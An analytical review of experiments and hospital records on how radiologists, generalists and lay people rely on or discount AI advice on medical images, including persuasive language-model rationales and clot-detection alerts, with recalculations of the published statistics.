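Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, directly measured the harm from wrong advice on chest films. Six radiologists with 1 to 14 years of experience read the same 90 films, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. For each film, they decided whether the patient needed a follow-up CT scan.

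The first session had no AI. In the other three, an experimenter read out a result of "normal" or "abnormal" that supposedly came from an AI system. A member of the team had chosen the results, which were wrong for 4 films with cancer and 8 without. In one session the radiologists were told that the AI's results would be deleted, and in the other two that they would be kept on file. In one of those two, a box also marked the suspicious area on each film labelled abnormal. The team left out one radiologist who had doubted the cover story, so the findings come from five people.

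| | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Unneeded CT scans when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI results deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI results kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI results kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The first row shows what the radiologists decided about the same films without AI. Wrong AI results did harm, and did more where the radiologists had been less sure. Without AI, they caught nearly all of the four cancers, but they lost about 31% of those right answers with a wrong "normal" on file. On the eight films without cancer, they had been right only about half the time, and they lost about 71% of those right answers with a wrong "abnormal". They may also have accepted a wrong "abnormal" more readily because an unneeded scan is usually a smaller mistake than a missed cancer.

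The differences among the three AI sessions are less convincing. Unneeded scans were more common when the results stayed on file than when the team said it would delete them (86.0% against 80.5%, p = 0.03). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are less willing to contradict an AI system when the disagreement is recorded. This is plausible, but the difference amounts to about two of the 40 readings (five radiologists reading eight films each), so the low p value depends heavily on the statistical model. The rate of missed cancers did not differ significantly between keeping and deleting the results.

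On films with cancers that the AI had wrongly classified as normal, the radiologists missed 33.0% of the cancers in the session without boxes and 20.7% in the session with them (p = 0.04), a difference of two or three readings out of 20. The boxes can't have pointed to these cancers, because the AI marked nothing on those films. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other films saved effort, which left the radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice is another possible explanation, since the session with boxes always came last.

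Five radiologists are too few to show whether experience helped. Their errors do show that an AI's failure to flag a cancer can lead radiologists to miss one they would have found on their own. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study that found the same effect in ten readers from England's National Health Service breast screening programme. On cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, and they spent less time looking at the cancers.

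### Experience and the average effect of AI

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for what distinguishes radiologists who gain from AI. They analysed how 140 radiologists read chest films from a pool of 324 patients, with and without AI. The AI gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 findings, such as a pneumothorax or an enlarged heart, and the radiologists gave their own probabilities. The reference answer was the average estimate of five experienced chest radiologists. If the reference was 90 and a radiologist answered 70, her error was 20 points.

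The effect of AI ranged from an improvement of about 1.4 points for one radiologist to a loss of about 1.3 for another. These averages are small partly because most findings were absent from most films. When Yu and colleagues split the radiologists into those who gained more than the median and those who gained less, the two halves differed by 0.83 points. No characteristic that divided the radiologists into two equal groups could have produced a larger difference.

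The team then used three facts about each radiologist to try to predict who would gain more: whether they had more than six years of experience, whether they specialised in chest imaging, and whether they had used AI tools. The half predicted to gain more improved by 0.070 points, and the half predicted to gain less improved by 0.091. Neither the three facts together nor years of experience alone predicted who would gain more. Both estimates have margins of error of about 0.3 points, so the team could have missed a modest effect of experience.

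This doesn't contradict Dratsch and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Yu and colleagues averaged over right and wrong advice, and the AI was usually close to the reference. When it was far off, it did serious harm:

| Error in the AI's probability | Average effect of AI on the radiologist's error |
|---|---|
| Under 20 points | 0.7 points better |
| 20 to 40 | 1.5 points worse |
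| 40 to 60 | 3.6 points worse |
| 60 to 80 | 6.6 points worse |
| Over 80 | 16.8 points worse |

The top row is based on 176,130 predictions and the bottom row on only 371, so experienced radiologists could have lost much less than their juniors in the bottom rows without visibly changing the overall average. Checking this would require comparing the experience groups on the films where the AI was badly wrong, but the published comparison by experience does not separate those films.

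Yu and colleagues also found that radiologists who read poorly without AI did not reliably gain more from it. They measured skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, because a radiologist who has an unlucky run of films without AI looks like a weak reader and will probably do better on her next set with or without help. Using the same run to measure both would make AI seem to help weak readers most. When the team deliberately did this, a strong but false association appeared between low skill and improvement with AI.

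Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reached a different conclusion about skill. Among 68 radiologists from the same research project, those with lower unaided ability gained more from AI, as did those with a more accurate sense of how often they were right. The two samples appear to share only 33 people, so the results could differ for that reason alone. The finding about self-knowledge is more interesting here, because a radiologist needs to know when she is likely to be wrong if an AI system disagrees with her. It is unclear whether years of experience improve that self-knowledge.

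### Giving AI too little weight

Both analyses use data from an experiment by economists and computer scientists, who concluded that radiologists rely on AI too little. The study first circulated in 2023, and its newest version, *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), reports on 227 radiologists. Its main analysis covers two broad findings: hazy or dense areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists on these findings.

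Seeing the AI's probabilities brought the radiologists' own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Only 16% of the radiologists said afterwards that they considered the AI inaccurate.

To see what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who combines evidence according to the rules of probability. Such a reader starts with her own odds that a finding is present and multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the model lets each part have its own weight:

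log(final odds) = b × log(strength of AI evidence) + d × log(own odds)

For the ideal reader, both weights are 1. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight (*b*) of 0.26 and their own evidence a weight (*d*) of 0.88. Agarwal and colleagues call this form of under-reliance "automation neglect".

The radiologists also mistakenly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. This sometimes led them to give the AI too much weight, even though they generally gave it too little. Suppose a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 20%. The AI's warning is based on the same shadow, so it adds no new information and she should stay at 20%. If she treats the warning as new evidence that multiplies the odds by four, then even with the low weight of 0.26 she ends up at about 30%.

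Agarwal and colleagues found that AI improved some readings and worsened others. In about a quarter of readings, the AI's evidence pointed the right way, and treating it as independent of the radiologist's own did not overstate it. In these readings, AI reduced the radiologists' distance from the reference answer by 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. In about half, the evidence pointed the right way but treating it as independent exaggerated it, and the distance grew by 0.032. In the rest, treating it as independent pointed radiologists in the wrong direction, and the distance grew by 0.042. Weighted by frequency, the three effects almost exactly cancel, so the average showed no benefit.

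Non-specialists also discount AI. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish primary care physicians a test result for imaginary patients with a possible urinary infection. They told some physicians that the result came from AI and others that it came from a dipstick, a common urine test. Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, although the accuracy was the same.

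### How the same reader can make both errors

Dratsch and colleagues and Bernstein and colleagues studied what happens when the AI's advice is wrong. On those images, moving towards the AI's answer means moving away from the correct one. Agarwal and colleagues looked at all the advice, most of which contained useful information, and asked whether radiologists used enough of it. A radiologist who always gives AI advice the same weight can therefore over-rely on it in one kind of experiment and under-rely on it in the other.

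The example below uses published figures. Bernstein and colleagues' sham AI marked 41 of 45 films with cancer as abnormal, and 8 of 45 films without cancer. "Abnormal" was therefore about five times as likely on a film with cancer as on one without, so an ideal reader who saw that label would multiply her odds that the film showed cancer by about five. The last column shows results for a radiologist who uses the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, although those estimates are for other findings and a different AI.

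| Radiologist's own estimate of cancer | Ideal reader after "abnormal" | Radiologist with the estimated weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 18% |
| 40% | 77% | 52% |

Suppose the radiologist orders a CT scan whenever she thinks cancer is more likely than not. At 40% she would have sent the patient home, but the AI's advice raised her estimate to 52%, so she orders the scan. If the film shows no cancer, she has abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice, and Bernstein and colleagues would count an error. Yet she gave the advice far less weight than it deserved. The ideal reader would also have ordered the scan, and with more confidence, because she could not have known that this "abnormal" was one of the eight wrong ones.

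The study designs also encourage different behaviour. A radiologist can simply accept a BI-RADS category because it is a complete answer, whereas a probability lets her move her own estimate part of the way towards the AI's. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct AI suggestions, while Agarwal and colleagues showed their radiologists the AI's output for 50 example patients and described its measured accuracy. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories can also be hard to tell apart, so a radiologist may not have a firm opinion of her own.

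Experience may affect how radiologists respond to advice by making them firmer in their initial judgements. In the example, the radiologist who starts at 10% weighs the advice exactly as the one who starts at 40% does, but she stays well below the point at which she would order a scan. If years of practice make radiologists more certain on films they read correctly, senior radiologists will resist more wrong advice without being any better at recognising it. The same certainty would make them harder to correct on films they misread.

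## Experiments with written reasoning from language models

A language model can explain its suggestion in writing. This explanation, called a *rationale*, gives a physician more to check than a label or a marked region does, but it can also persuade. For the hypothetical man with a small pneumothorax, a model might suggest "rib fracture, no pneumothorax" and add that the outline of a rib is broken and that lung markings reach the chest wall on both sides. The second claim could prompt Dr A to look at the top of the right lung, where she would see that the markings stop before the chest wall. Or she could assume that the software had already examined the edge of the lung, and not check it herself.

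### Ten readers, one good model and one poor one

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment that Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays, CT, MRI or PET scans. According to *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a post on the blog of the imaging company RT Medical, the readers first worked without help, then used one of two language models, chosen at random, in a second session. The cases came from a Korean teaching collection, so they were probably harder and more unusual than those in routine practice.

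In one setup, GPT-5 received the patient's details and a radiologist's written description of the images, and was right 76% of the time. In the other, the older GPT-4o received the details and the images themselves, and was right 27% of the time. If the readers saw the two setups equally often, about half of the suggestions were wrong, compared with a quarter in the 2021 experiment. That gave the team many chances to observe over-reliance, but also gave readers good reason to become suspicious.

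Two cases show that a good rationale can lead readers to a wrong diagnosis as well as a right one. In the first, a 50-year-old woman had a solitary fibrous tumour, an unusual growth in the lining of the lung. The model suggested a different tumour, synovial sarcoma. Its rationale, an accurate-sounding description of the CT scan, scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In the second, a man with diabetes had a fungal infection called mucormycosis, which three of five readers missed at first. The model identified the infection with a rationale that scored 5 out of 5, and all five readers then chose the right diagnosis.

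Across the whole experiment, better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept wrong ones (odds ratio 1.71). Readers with more expertise accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54).

### Turning odds ratios into percentages

The odds of accepting a suggestion are the share accepted divided by the share not accepted. An odds ratio multiplies those odds. Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong suggestions. With an odds ratio of 1.71:

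odds before = 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67

odds after = 0.67 × 1.71 = 1.14

share accepted = 1.14 ÷ (1 + 1.14) = 53%

The change in percentage points depends on the starting rate. The starting rates below are invented:

| Wrong suggestions accepted at the start | 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a better rationale (× 1.71) | 16% | 53% | 80% |
| With more expertise (× 0.54) | 6% | 26% | 56% |
| With both | 9% | 38% | 68% |

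In the bottom row, expertise roughly cancels the effect of the better rationale. However, AuntMinnie does not report how large a difference in rationale quality the odds ratio of 1.71 represents. If it represents one point on the five-point quality scale, a rationale that is two points better would multiply the odds by 1.71², or about 2.9, and expertise would cancel only part of that increase.

Better rationales may also have made readers worse at telling right advice from wrong. The odds ratio for accepting a suggestion was 1.71 when it was wrong and 1.27 when it was right (equivalent to 0.79 for rejecting it). If readers started by accepting 80% of right suggestions and 40% of wrong ones, a better rationale would raise these rates to about 84% and 53%, narrowing the gap from 40 percentage points to about 30. The evidence for this narrowing is suggestive. If the two estimates are treated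 as independent, the published p values imply a p value of about 0.10 or lower for the difference between them.

The rationales may not fully explain why readers accepted wrong diagnoses. Song and colleagues scored the quality of the rationales that the models happened to produce. A plausible wrong diagnosis is easier to argue for than an absurd one, and readers would probably accept it more often even without a rationale. Synovial sarcoma, for example, is a reasonable guess for a mass in the chest wall. To isolate the effect of the writing, an experimenter would have to randomly assign strong and weak rationales to the same wrong diagnosis.

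### Who counted as an expert

AuntMinnie divides the readers into high and low expertise without defining either. RT Medical describes the high-expertise group as subspecialised. Neither account mentions a reader from outside radiology. A companion study by Song and colleagues also had ten readers, five of them thoracic radiologists (specialists in chest imaging) and five radiology residents. The *Radiology* experiment probably used a similar split, so the odds ratio of 0.54 most likely compares chest specialists with radiologists in training. It gives no direct estimate for internists or emergency physicians.

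Song and colleagues conclude that expertise may protect against persuasive but wrong rationales. Experts accepted wrong suggestions less often, but this may again partly reflect skill at reading images, and it does not show that good writing swayed them less. Showing that would require testing whether rationale quality had a smaller effect on experts, and AuntMinnie reports no such test.

The paper reports an interaction between readers' expertise and the model's stated confidence. Readers made better decisions when the model stated high confidence (odds ratio 3.82), presumably because confident suggestions were more often right. This association was weaker among experts, by a factor of 0.79. If the analysis simply split readers into high and low expertise, the odds ratio for experts was about 3.0, so they also did considerably better when the model was confident.

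Readers who were more confident in their own diagnosis also accepted fewer wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.80). This fits the earlier idea that experienced radiologists resist wrong advice partly because they hold firmer opinions. AuntMinnie gives no odds ratio for how expertise or self-confidence affected the rejection of correct suggestions.

### Better descriptions produce better advice

Expertise can also improve the advice. AuntMinnie credits radiologists' written descriptions with raising the model's accuracy from 27% to 76%, but the two setups used different models as well as different inputs, so the whole increase cannot be attributed to the descriptions. The companion study, published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in May 2026, is a fairer test because it used the same model throughout. According to the medical education site Omnicuris, Gemini 3.0 Pro was right on 52.7%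 of 93 difficult chest cases when it read the CT, MRI and PET/CT images directly, and on 63.9% when it worked from the readers' descriptions. The gain was 11 points, compared with 49 in the other experiment.

The model was more accurate when thoracic radiologists wrote the descriptions (67.3%) than when residents did (60.4%). Over 93 cases, a thoracic radiologist would therefore receive about 30 wrong suggestions and a resident about 37. The specialist would have fewer opportunities to over-rely on the model, regardless of how well she spots mistakes.

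If Dr B overlooks the air at the top of the lung, he leaves it out of his description. The model then reasons from what he wrote and may repeat his mistake with a convincing argument for it. He would take its agreement as confirmation, although the model never had the evidence that could have corrected him.

Residents' accuracy nevertheless rose from 56.8% to 65.2% with the model's help. They did better than they would have by copying the model, which scored only 60.4% from their descriptions. The thoracic radiologists' accuracy did not change significantly. These averages do not show how many correct answers either group changed to wrong ones.

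An experiment with brain MRI did include readers from outside radiology. According to AuntMinnie, four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents and four neurology or neurosurgery residents without formal radiology training each read 40 scans. They wrote down their findings and diagnoses, then saw suggestions that GPT-4.1 had generated from those findings. The accuracy of the suggestions again depended on who had written the findings. AuntMinnieEurope reports that GPT-4.1 and two other models were right in 78.8% to 83.8% of cases when they used the neuroradiologists' findings. The least experienced readers benefited most from the suggestions, even though they gave the model less useful findings.

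### A plain answer, a list or an argument

Song and colleagues gave every reader a rationale, whereas Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) varied the form of the advice in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and randomly assigned them to four groups. One group received no advice. The other three each received GPT-4's output in a different form: a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

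Each radiologist typed a diagnosis for the same 20 cases from a *New England Journal of Medicine* picture quiz. Every case had a short history and at least one CT or MRI image, but none of the images was a chest X-ray. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| | Plain answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4 | 75% | 65% (first on the list) | 80% |
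| Radiologists' gain over no advice | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |
| Right diagnosis followed | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Wrong diagnosis followed | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

The results are given as ranges because the team counted cases separately by whether the explanation was also right. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant (95% interval 5.3 to 19.2 points). It was also 7.2 points larger than the gain from a plain answer (95% interval 0.3 to 14.2).

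The bottom row shows that radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain answer. This gives little support to Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. Radiologists were more accurate with step-by-step reasoning because GPT-4 was right on 16 cases instead of 15 and they were more likely to accept its right answers. The reasoning seems to have reduced under-reliance but left over-reliance roughly unchanged.

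The team tried in two ways to remove the effect of differences in GPT-4's accuracy between formats. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were right, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage over a plain answer (p = 0.016). When the team kept only cases on which all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. On those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with a list and 89.6% with a plain answer, against 77.6% without advice. GPT-4 must have been right on nearly all of these cases for the scores to be that high, so the second check provides almost no evidence about wrong advice.

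Mistakes in the reasoning did not make radiologists less likely to follow a correct diagnosis either. They followed it 94.0% of the time when the step-by-step explanation was wrong and 90.8% of the time when the explanation was right. Some may have recognised the diagnosis from the images and ignored the text. But if they had been checking each step of the argument, a faulty step should have made at least some of them hesitate.

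When the advice was wrong, radiologists did by far the worst with the list of five diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options look complete, so radiologists stop searching for a sixth, although such lists are familiar from ordinary practice and might be expected to encourage physicians to consider alternatives. The wrong answers may also have been harder to reject. For a patient whose eye melanoma had spread through her body, GPT-4's list began with "metastatic carcinoma", which correctly identified the spread but not the type of cancer. Some radiologists might have given the same answer unaided. The group without advice read the same cases, so comparing the two groups' answers could show how many of these mistakes the list caused.

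The experiment offers only limited evidence about expertise. General radiologists scored higher with step-by-step reasoning than with the list across all cases (p = 0.011), as did subspecialists on cases in their own field (p = 0.003). But the subspecialists worked on a different set of cases, and the paper does not compare how often the two groups followed wrong advice. Radiologists in every group also scored lower than GPT-4 alone, so even these specialists would have scored higher on average if they had agreed with it more.

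### Skin images, lay people and generalists

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with photographs of skin, which show the sharpest contrast between experts and others. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the experiments appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026 under a new title. In the first, 623 members of the public judged whether 12 skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The AI was right on ten and wrong on two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heatmap, similar images or a written explanation.

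| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Prediction with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

A separate image classifier made the prediction, and a language model then explained it. When the classifier wrongly labelled an irregular mole as a melanoma, the language model described the mole's uneven shape as a sign of cancer. Because the explanation was written to support a prediction already made, it was poorly suited to exposing a mistake. Lay people also trusted explanations that dermatologists had rated as low quality.

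On average, the written explanation still helped, because the AI was usually right. It added 4.8 points to the benefit of correct advice and 6.5 points to the harm of incorrect advice. If those figures stayed constant, a written explanation would do better than a prediction alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, with no options to choose from. Wrong AI advice barely changed their accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. In Zewe's Massachusetts Institute of Technology news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author, Orson Xu, says this is because clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an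 opinion.

The accuracy figures only weakly support that account. As in Solomon and colleagues' experiment, the physicians had little accuracy to lose, because without AI their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The lay people started at 69.7% and lost 21.1 points, about 30% of their right answers. If the physicians had also lost 30% of theirs, their accuracy would have fallen by 3.5 points. The experiment could easily have missed so small a drop, since each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions and the physicians were divided among four kinds of explanation.

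The physicians also made little use of correct advice in their first answer. With AI, their first diagnosis was correct about 33% of the time, although the AI was correct on about 79% of images, so they put its correct suggestion first in at most about 42% of the cases where it made one. Many listed it second or third, since the correct diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time. Physicians who rarely put the AI's suggestion first will rarely put its mistakes first, even if they can't tell which suggestions are mistakes.

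Xu and colleagues say that the two experiments are not directly comparable. To compare levels of training on one task, they gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they misdiagnosed every image the AI got wrong and were right only where it was right. After adjustment, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% interval 0.4 to 13.0). But this label has the same problem as "susceptible" in the 2021 experiment. Someone with an 11.5% chance of knowing each diagnosis would get two images wrong 78% of the time without any advice. Students may have qualified more often simply because they knew less dermatology.

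The physicians in the skin study were generalists interpreting images outside any specialist training, which makes them more like internists reading chest X-rays than like radiologists. Because no dermatologists took part, the study cannot show what specialist training adds. Its result for generalists cannot be assumed to apply to chest X-rays. In the 2021 experiment, the wrong advice also came with written findings that supported it, and internists and emergency physicians accepted about 62% of it.

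## Records from hospitals that use AI on images

In the experiments described so far, physicians read a limited set of cases, and no patient depended on their answers. Hospital records cover real patients over months or years, so they can show whether physicians treat AI advice differently after seeing it turn out right or wrong many times. But hospitals rarely randomize which patients get AI advice, and usually nobody establishes the right diagnosis for every image. The largest set of records also covers only radiologists, with no internists or emergency physicians for comparison.

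### Blood clots on CT scans

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) analysed 117,063 scans for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. Between 2012 and 2024, 389 radiologists interpreted the scans at eight sites of one health system. The sites introduced AI between August 2019 and July 2022.

These were CT scans, not chest X-rays. On CT with contrast dye, a clot appears as a dark gap in a bright vessel, and the software displayed the slice where it had found one. A radiologist can check that more directly than a faint shadow on a chest X-ray, so the rates below may not apply to chest X-rays.

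When the software detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the reading list and displayed an orange alert. The records contain both an AI result and a radiologist's diagnosis for 53,880 scans:

| Share of scans | Radiologist found a clot | Radiologist found none |
|---|---|---|
| AI found a clot | 8.9% | 1.7% |
| AI found none | 1.6% | 87.8% |

Radiologists rejected about 16% of the AI's positive flags and overrode about 2% of its negative results. They rejected nearly 30% of positive flags in the first year, but this share fell to about 12% by the second year and then roughly levelled off.

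Radiologists who accepted a flag may not have relied on it. They had usually opened the scan before the alert arrived, so they could have found the clot themselves.

The lack of random assignment also makes the effect on patients hard to judge. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe mortality as roughly unchanged after the rollout, but the share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.3% to 5.1%, or about five standard errors. The AI period included the Covid-19 pandemic and a larger share of emergency scans, so the rise is not good evidence that AI harmed patients, though the figures can't rule out harm either.

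### How much do radiologists differ?

Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive flags, while others accepted nearly all of them. In the first year, the 5% who disagreed most with the AI rejected at least about 65% of its positive flags. That threshold fell to 30% by the second year and rose to about 50% by the fifth. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that some radiologists deferred too much at first and later returned to more independent judgement.

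Part of this spread probably arises because many radiologists saw few flags. Small numbers had a similar effect with the "susceptible" physicians in the 2021 experiment. The quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read 300 between them, which works out to less than one flag each. The next quarter saw about four flags each. If every radiologist had the same 16% chance of rejecting any flag, about 12% of those who saw four would still reject at least half. The busiest quarter saw about 105 flags each, enough to measure individual habits, but the published spread combines them with radiologists who saw far fewer.

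Radiologists' acceptance of the AI's positive flags did not clearly depend on experience. Those more than 20 years out of medical school accepted 80.6%, and those in their first five years accepted 83.4%. Laboratory experiments found that very experienced radiologists were more resistant to wrong advice, but these records do not separate right flags from wrong ones.

### Why radiologists rejected fewer flags

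Radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, in which case their growing trust was justified, or they may have begun checking less carefully. The software or the mix of patients may have changed, so that fewer flags deserved rejection. Fear of liability for overruling a flag could also have raised acceptance, whether or not the flag was right.

The invented numbers below show how three different histories could produce the same fall. Each row describes 100 positive flags.

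| | Wrong flags rejected | Right flags rejected | Wrong flags accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified trust, first year | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Justified trust, second year | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Growing deference, first year | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Growing deference, second year | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Better software, first year | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Better software, second year | 10 | 2 | 0 |

In every case, radiologists reject 30 flags in the first year and 12 in the second. Patients receive 15 false diagnoses only in the case where radiologists increasingly defer to the AI, and a hospital would find those only by re-examining flags that its radiologists had accepted.

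A change in the mix of emergency and other patients explains little of the fall in the rejection rate. Emergency scans rose from 56% of the total before AI to 75% afterwards, but radiologists rejected flags at similar rates on emergency scans (15.9%) and other scans (17.2%). Even a complete switch to emergency scans would have lowered the rejection rate by only 1.3 percentage points, and the rate also fell among emergency scans alone.

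Changes in the software and the workforce are harder to rule out. The developer improved the interface during the study, though Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the core functions stayed the same. They do not report the flags' accuracy by year. More sites adopted the system over time, and the average radiologist read these scans in only about 20 months of the AI period. The second-year figure therefore comes from a partly different group of radiologists.

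The number of clots diagnosed could help distinguish between these explanations. The software flagged 10.7% of scans, so if radiologists rejected 18 fewer of every 100 flags and nothing else changed, they would diagnose about 1.9 more clots per 100 scans. We would expect that rise from either justified trust or deference, but not from better software that raised fewer false alarms. The monthly diagnosis rate varied between 7% and 14% with no visible shift, but a rise of 1.9 points would be easy to miss amid that variation. Yearly rates would be precise enough to show it.

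Radiologists continued to diagnose clots in 2% to 3% of the scans the software had marked negative. This is weak evidence against a general increase in deference, which should also have led them to override fewer negative results. They could still have become more deferential to alerts alone, since an orange alert is harder to ignore than the grey marker on a negative scan.

### What the follow-up scans can settle

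Some patients had a second scan within 30 days. When the radiologist had rejected the AI's flag on the first scan, this kind of disagreement never recurred on the second. In 65.4% of these cases, neither the radiologist nor the AI found a clot on the second scan, so their agreement does not suggest that the radiologist had given in. In 30.8%, both found a clot.

These percentages correspond to 17 and 8 patients out of 26. Using 26 as the total also reproduces one of the paper's published test statistics. The 95% interval for the 30.8% is about 17% to 50%. Only about one in twenty patients with a rejected flag had a second scan, probably those who got worse or whose doctors had doubts. A clot on the second scan could also have formed after the first.

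The follow-up scans are even less informative about accepted flags, which matter most for over-reliance. If a patient has no clot two weeks after an accepted flag, the flag may have been wrong or the treatment may have worked. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also do not break down the follow-up results by year. The scans are therefore almost no help in distinguishing justified trust in the AI from deference to it.

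Expert review of the original scans is more useful, but two such reviews reached opposite results. Iversen (2026), in *AI for pulmonary embolism detection shows high agreement with radiologists*, describes a study of 32,501 scans at Northwell Health in which thoracic radiologists reviewed every disagreement between the AI and the original radiologist. Where only the AI had flagged a clot, the reviewers sided with the original radiologist 85.6% of the time. In *Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, which covered 3,316 patients, the AI found 694 real clots and raised two false alarms. If a radiologist had rejected 30% of those flags, nearly all of the rejections would have been mistakes. The same fall in rejections could therefore improve diagnosis with one system and worsen it with another.

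The Northwell review also could not detect over-reliance on a wrong flag. If a radiologist accepted a wrong flag from the AI, the two agreed, so the reviewers never saw the case.

### Agreement on routine chest X-rays

Chest X-ray software and physicians agree less often. *Routine Usage of AI-based Chest X-ray Reading Support* (Ridder, Preuhs and colleagues, 2022) analysed about 1,400 films from one month at ten German sites where the team had installed a Siemens Healthineers product. The software's output matched the physician's opinion in eight out of ten cases. The study had no reference diagnosis to show which was right when they disagreed. Two members of the team worked for Siemens Healthineers.

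In interviews, radiologists slightly preferred software whose negative results they could trust, while other clinicians tended to prefer software whose positive flags were usually right. Software with reliable positive flags would give a clinician fewer false alarms to accept by mistake.

Kromrey, Steiner and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Spectrum*, compared another product with radiologists' reports on 1,506 patients in Greifswald. The original readers had not seen the AI's output. Two thoracic radiologists who could see it then reviewed the disagreements. Even after this review, the AI and the radiologists agreed on all four findings studied in only 57.1% of patients. Agreement on each finding ranged from 82% for pneumonia to 90% for pleural effusion. The overall figure is lower because it excludes every patient with a disagreement on any of the four.

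The reviewers rejected about 61% of the AI's pneumonia flags and about 70% of its nodule flags. The software had mistaken nipple shadows and catheters for nodules, and dense breast tissue for pneumonia. Radiologists accepted 88% of clot flags after the first year. A physician who accepted this product's nodule flags at the same rate would give many patients a false diagnosis.

A Korean hospital that shows AI output on every adult chest film surveyed its physicians about the AI. *Hospital-wide survey of clinical experience with artificial intelligence* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports complete answers from 78 clinicians and 13 radiologists.

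| Average answer | Clinicians | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Films on which they consult the AI | 45.9% | 82.5% |
| Readings changed after consulting it | 20.9% | 15.9% |
| Trust in the AI, out of 100 | 64.9 | 66.5 |

The clinicians and radiologists showed a statistically significant difference only in how often they consulted the AI. The clinicians did not report trusting it more than the radiologists did. But both groups answered from memory, and their answers do not show whether those who changed their reading after consulting the AI had corrected a mistake or abandoned a right answer.

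### Acting before the radiologist reports

Over-reliance by a non-specialist is most dangerous when the patient goes home before a radiologist has seen the film. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) describes a public primary care clinic in Singapore whose routine allows for this. If the AI labels a film normal, the doctor may look at it and discharge the patient, and a radiologist reports by the next day. If the AI labels it abnormal, a radiologist reports the same day. Doctors can depart from either rule, and the clinic can recall patients.

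Between May and July 2025, the AI labelled 177 of 587 films normal. An earlier local test found that 91.3% of its "normal" labels were correct. If that rate held in the clinic, about 15 of the 177 films showed an abnormality, and the doctor's own reading was the only check before the patient left.

Kuang and colleagues interviewed 20 of the doctors but did not measure their errors. Doctors who were confident in reading chest films valued the AI because it let them act sooner. Less confident doctors preferred to wait for the radiologist. If they behave as they describe, the doctors least able to catch an AI mistake are also the least likely to act on one. Several also said that the AI flagged too much, which gave them a reason to distrust its positive results.

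*Reducing Time to Clinical Decision (TCD) after Chest X-Ray in NHGP* (2025), from the same group of clinics, reports that decisions came 12 minutes sooner on average and that recalls did not visibly increase. The recall rate is mildly reassuring, but the rate includes only mistakes that a radiologist later noticed and considered serious enough to bring the patient back.

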